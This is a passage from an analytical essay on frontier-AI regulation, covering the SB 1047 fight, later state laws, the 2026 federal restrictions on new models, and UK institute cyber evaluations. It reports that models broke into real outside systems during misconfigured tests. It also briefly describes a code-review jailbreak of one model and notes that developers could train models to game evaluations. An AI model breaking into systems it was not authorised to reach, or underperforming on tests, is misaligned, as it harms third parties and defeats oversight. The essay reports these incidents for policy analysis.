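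The claim about closed models holds up best after the amendments. a16z was right that the committee and the tax credits protected nobody, since any credit would have needed a separate law. The duty to guard against dangerous modifications was a larger problem. A company can control modifications to a model it keeps on its own servers, but according to Brookings, someone could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found it careless to publish a dangerous model's weights at all, though ordinary negligence law might lead to the same finding without SB 1047.

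The letter also made two arguments that are hard to reconcile. a16z said the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, which assumes that it reached far beyond California, but also said developers could escape it by leaving the state. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California.

### The campaign and its opponents

a16z had started its public campaign in June. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, its partner Anjney Midha (2024) said there should be "zero liability at the model layer" and urged Californians to phone their Assembly members. He also said developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for the listed dangers. The July text stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

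Other groups then joined the campaign. More than 140 companies signed Y Combinator's letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), wrote to the Assembly on 6 August, partly about provisions that had already been removed. It quoted a duty to rule out any "hazardous capability", which the July text no longer imposed on developers. In September, after the amendments, it asked for a veto. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, warned that burdens on open developers would make start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems.

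A public petition, the *Open Letter* to Newsom, listed 228 signatories, at least four of them twice. They included the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, Yann LeCun of New York University, Guillaume Verdon and several people from a16z. Its central sentence, about a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business, matches almost word for word one that Fortune (2024) had quoted from a16z's June letter.

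In one of the more substantive comments under the petition, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that a duty of reasonable care would keep safety practices from changing, because the safest legal course is to copy everyone else. The final text gave his argument some support, since courts would have had to consider whether a developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of its peers. A developer with a better but unfamiliar method would have had to persuade a court that the method was better.

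In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Stoica warned that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese developers caught up anyway, as Kimi K3 showed in 2026. This does not refute his prediction, which was conditional on the bill passing, but regulation in California was plainly not the deciding factor.

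Critics of the campaign also traced how its claims spread. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a LessWrong post, follows talking points from a16z to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then to members of Congress and finally to Nancy Pelosi. a16z had invested in Li's start-up, and Lovely says in *Lies and deception* that Li did not disclose this in her article against the bill. Lovely also reported that a16z had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Both accounts come from people sympathetic to the bill, and its opponents could have reached the same objections independently. Lovely accepts that some of the bill's critics, including Dean Ball, argued in good faith.

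The bill also had prominent supporters. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" and stressed that it relied on companies' own assessments of risk. More than a hundred Hollywood figures backed it, as did nearly 80 per cent of voters nationally in a YouGov poll cited by Fortune (2024). Elon Musk supported it, and so did Anthropic after winning amendments. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* argued that this opposition disproved claims that the bill was a plot by big AI companies to capture their regulator.

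### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for different reasons from a16z's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and compute and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

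Newsom said the thresholds might miss dangerous small models, while a16z said they would catch too many small developers. Trade groups had also argued, in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), that the harms were "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties. Newsom rejected that reasoning, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

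Andrew Ng still celebrated in his letter to readers, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, which begins "We won!" Ng (2024) thanked Casado for organising "significant community efforts" and credited LeCun, Li, Andreessen and Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, among others. He repeated his view that laws should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. He quoted Newsom's call for evidence but left out the passage about not waiting for a catastrophe.

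That December, Casado said that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias and should be a voice in the debate without driving it (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). He hoped academics and technologists would lead it instead. He still thought SB 1047 was the worst of the year's AI bills because it made developers liable, though he allowed that such liability was "maybe" worth having for AI.

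### The state laws that passed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised, along with published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the audits, the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most of the argument about harm to start-ups no longer applies.

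New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on terms that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The act keeps the 72-hour deadline, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum would have been $100 million for a training run that cost $1 billion.

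Illinois restored one of the missing parts, independent audits, with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047. None of the three laws requires official approval before a release.

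### Preemption and campaign money

Opponents of these laws turned to Washington for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the interstate commerce grounds that a16z had used against SB 1047. In the same order, he threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a proposal that Congress could enact. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and California's took effect weeks later. Hochul and the Illinois legislature also went ahead despite the order.

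a16z's founders had meanwhile turned to elections. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, which they published in July 2024 at the height of the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) declared bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, or "Little Tech". They promised to support politicians who helped start-ups and oppose those who did not, whatever their party. The super PAC Leading the Future, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, began work on similar lines in August 2025.

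Reports of the founders' donations measure different things, so adding their figures together would probably count some of the money twice. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported in April that the two men had given $25 million, leaving the committee with over $51 million in hand. By July, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, counted $25 million from Andreessen personally and $50 million from a16z. The figures agree if each founder had given $25 million by then and the $50 million is their joint total.

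In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) measured spending rather than donations, and included a rival network, Public First, which favours tighter rules. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. Together the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. More than two-fifths of that, $21.3 million, was spent for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress.

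The networks were much more cautious about the November general election. As of 29 October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races, and Leading the Future had spent modestly, mostly in safe seats. Sledge attributes this caution to the committees noticing how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated public anger over data centres and automation. However, spending in safe seats also fits the strategy in *The Little Tech Agenda*, because a donor who wants allies in Congress benefits from backing candidates who are almost certain to win.

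## Whether outside bodies can judge frontier models

Elections can settle who writes the rules for AI, but not whether anyone outside the developers could apply them well. Opponents who doubt that outsiders can do this usually cite problems with measurement, staffing, speed or experience.

Experts have not agreed on how to tell whether a model is dangerous, as a16z argued in its 2024 letter against SB 1047. Without an agreed test, a regulator has to guess, and so does the developer, which uses the same immature tests to decide on a release. The developer knows its model better than an outsider does, but it also has a financial incentive to judge the model safe.

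Government bodies have trouble getting the rare specialists and large amounts of computing power needed to test a frontier model. AI companies pay far more than government salary scales allow, and public purchasing is slow. This objection applies only to government bodies, since developers already employ such specialists and a private auditor could match their pay.

An exceptional model may be ordinary six months later, while a law takes years to write and longer to amend. Developers' own safety rules go out of date just as fast, but a company can rewrite them whenever it likes.

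The argument from experience is that people learn to make a technology safe mainly by using it. Dean Ball argues in *What Should Be Done* that nobody could have invented modern cybersecurity when software was new, and that developers need data from large numbers of users to improve their safeguards. If he is right, neither an outside body nor the developer knows on release day whether a model's safeguards will hold. His point supports releasing a model in stages more than it supports leaving the decision to the developer.

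In 2026 the US government began restricting releases before it had solved any of these problems.

### Mythos and executive order 14409

In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. The test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

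Before May, the Trump administration had mostly opposed AI regulation. That month the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change. On 2 June President Trump signed executive order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

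The order provided for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, would use it to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". The order also provided for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The 30-day limit applies only to the period before release to those partners, so the order doesn't limit how long the public might wait.

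The order covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section, so the government kept all its other legal powers, and it used one of them ten days later.

### The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

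On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two new models, Mythos 5 and the related but more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. The department acted under export controls, the rules on passing sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

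According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws this exposed were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

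Anthropic had an obvious interest in this version of events. But if it is accurate, the way officials responded to the testing was more at fault than the testing itself. Officials had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases. The company still supported a power to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

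Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

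The government retreated quickly. Also on 26 June, it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), it lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back in public use the next day. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, after more tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decided when to release their models.

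Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, did not accept such denials and called the arrangement essentially a licensing regime, with rules that officials seemed to invent as they went along. A developer can in theory refuse a voluntary request, but after 12 June it knew that the government could impose a ban within a day.

The public lost access to Fable 5 for only about 19 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. Ball argues that even short delays are expensive, because a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, 13 days is about a tenth of it. A developer loses that income when the government holds it back but not its competitors, but if every leading developer waits equally long, much of the earning period starts later. An unpredictable delay is harder to plan for than a fixed one of the same length.

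### Competing explanations for the improvisation

Ball's main complaint in June was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected officials to refuse every request because they had no standard to apply. They relented within weeks, but the companies still had no published standard to meet.

He also doubted that the government had the people to write one. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. CAISI had hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired that person within days. Ball adds that the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos and could not communicate with other agencies. CAISI's work on GPT-5.6 shows that it could still test a model by early July. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions,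 which suggests CAISI depended partly on the company it was examining.

Some opponents of regulation blamed the government's restrictions on people who had warned about AI. Ball names Marc Andreessen among the industry figures who made this argument. Yann LeCun attributed the restrictions to Dario Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but he also criticised the administration for politicising AI and centralising control over it.

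Ball replies that the government reacted to the progress of the models, not to anybody's rhetoric. He and others had spent years urging officials to prepare so that they would not overreact later. Meanwhile, some officials and their allies outside government dismissed the danger, and a draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 called catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion". The administration had also given up one of its tools. In January 2025, as Just Security points out, Trump rescinded a Biden order under which the Commerce Department was to collect developers' results from red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses.

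This answer weakens the staffing objection, because an agency that its own government neglected is poor evidence of what a well-supported one could do. But it does not remove the objection, because if one president can discard what another has built, a law that depends on an expert agency may still be in force after the agency has lost its experts.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It then decided not to publish it, so only a select group of companies would know how the vetting worked (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) listed what the public and much of the industry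 still did not know: which models the framework covers, its thresholds, and which trusted partners get early access.

Test questions should stay secret because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, but that reason does not apply to the threshold. A small laboratory can ask officials whether its model qualifies but cannot work that out in advance, whereas the three largest companies saw a draft. This gives opponents who fear regulatory capture a strong example, although here the White House arranged it under a policy it presented as a rejection of burdensome regulation.

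Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Excluding open-weight models spares their developers the review they objected to. It also means the government looks most closely at the models a company can still withdraw.

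### The UK institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra

The best evidence that an outside body can measure a dangerous ability comes from Britain. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier tests, AISI had planted a weakness for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted way in, so a model had to discover a route the builders did not know about.

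The table shows the results as reported by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

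Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect public use. Switching off the safeguards was the right way to find out what the models can do, but it meant the test could not show how well the safeguards work, which was the question in the dispute over Fable 5.

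AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", the top level on its scale for cyber risk. OpenAI defines that level by what a model can do without human help, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A definition like this stays useful longer than a score on a particular test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, also reports a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Success on attacks against real software and hardware rose from 14 to 63 per cent at the easy level and from 17 to 39 per cent at the hard level, but neither model solved anything at the level above.

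A government body, a private tester and the developer reached compatible judgements using different methods, which is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can measure cyber capability. The government body did the most ambitious of this work, which is evidence against the claim that governments cannot hire the experts. But OpenAI had already given its models the highest rating. A developer that rated its model too low would be a harder test, and AISI has yet to run Zero Energy on other companies' models. AISI also did not have to decide whether OpenAI could release GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested an early version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI made its own decision to launch the model days later.

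The same results support the objection about speed. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Two models beat it every time on first use, so AISI can no longer use it to tell which of them, or of their successors, is more dangerous. An outside body would have to keep building harder tests, and each may take months.

Developers, private testing firms and government testers have all made mistakes in running such tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. CyberScoop reported a similar misconfiguration in July, during an evaluation of OpenAI's models by Irregular. AISI published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour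 in one of its own cyber tests, and in October it described new security measures and the work that remained.

### Licensed private auditors

Ball designed his proposal for government-licensed auditors largely to address the staffing problem. The auditors would be private organisations, so they could pay market salaries, buy computing power quickly and use AI to monitor a company continuously. One might specialise in cyber risks, another in biology, and a third in how a company controls AI that builds better AI. Ball also thinks that foreign governments would trust a private body more than a US agency. National security agencies would keep testing for the threats they know most about, such as foreign hackers.

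Ball gives several reasons for checking the whole company and not each model:

- Developers produce many models, and future ones may change weekly or differ for every user.
- Training methods improve so fast that an ability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less in a year, so legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics soon fail.
- Some of the danger comes from models that a company uses internally and never releases.

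This partly answers the objection about speed. It answers the objection about measurement less well, because at first the auditors would only check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Ball concedes this but argues that the leading laboratories are best placed to write the first standards, and that auditors who work inside several of them would learn enough to improve on those standards. His plan fits the argument from experience, since companies would keep releasing models to the public while the auditors learned.

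When Ball wrote the essay, he was about to join OpenAI, one of the companies the auditors would inspect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signalled support for the general idea, which makes it easier to enact but is also a reason to ask how strict the auditors would be. In accounting, companies choose and pay their auditors, who may go easy on a valuable client. The threat of losing a government licence would discourage such leniency only if officials could recognise a bad audit, so the government would still need some experts.

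Ball lists several ways to make developers seek certification, including protection from some lawsuits, preference in government purchasing, and a legal requirement for the largest laboratories. The last option gives opponents of licensing a further reason for caution, because an auditor could then shut a company out of the field by refusing to certify it, which is a stronger power than blocking one model.

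### The proposals in Congress

By June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed audits very similar to Ball's in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Later proposals gave the government a larger role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three such bills, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so they don't offer the preemption that a16z and its allies want.

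| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Problem it helps with | What opponents can still object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Audits close to Ball's design | Staffing, and partly speed | Companies' own frameworks may be weak |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Speed, since no fixed standard goes out of date | Officials could block a model without a standard to judge it by |
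| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Measurement, through its evaluations | It is licensing, and delay could become routine |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Measurement, and partly experience | Liability for developers, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

The three later proposals all depend on the Commerce Department hiring and keeping qualified staff. CAISI's record in 2026 makes that doubtful without more money and protection from political interference. Evaluators inside a company, as in the SAFE AI Act, could watch a model during training and internal use, so they would not have to start from nothing shortly before launch. They would still learn little about how millions of customers will use the model.

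The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which conflicts with the demand by a16z's Anjney Midha for no liability at the model layer. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had beaten a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and less than eight months later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten a hardened one in 12 of 12.
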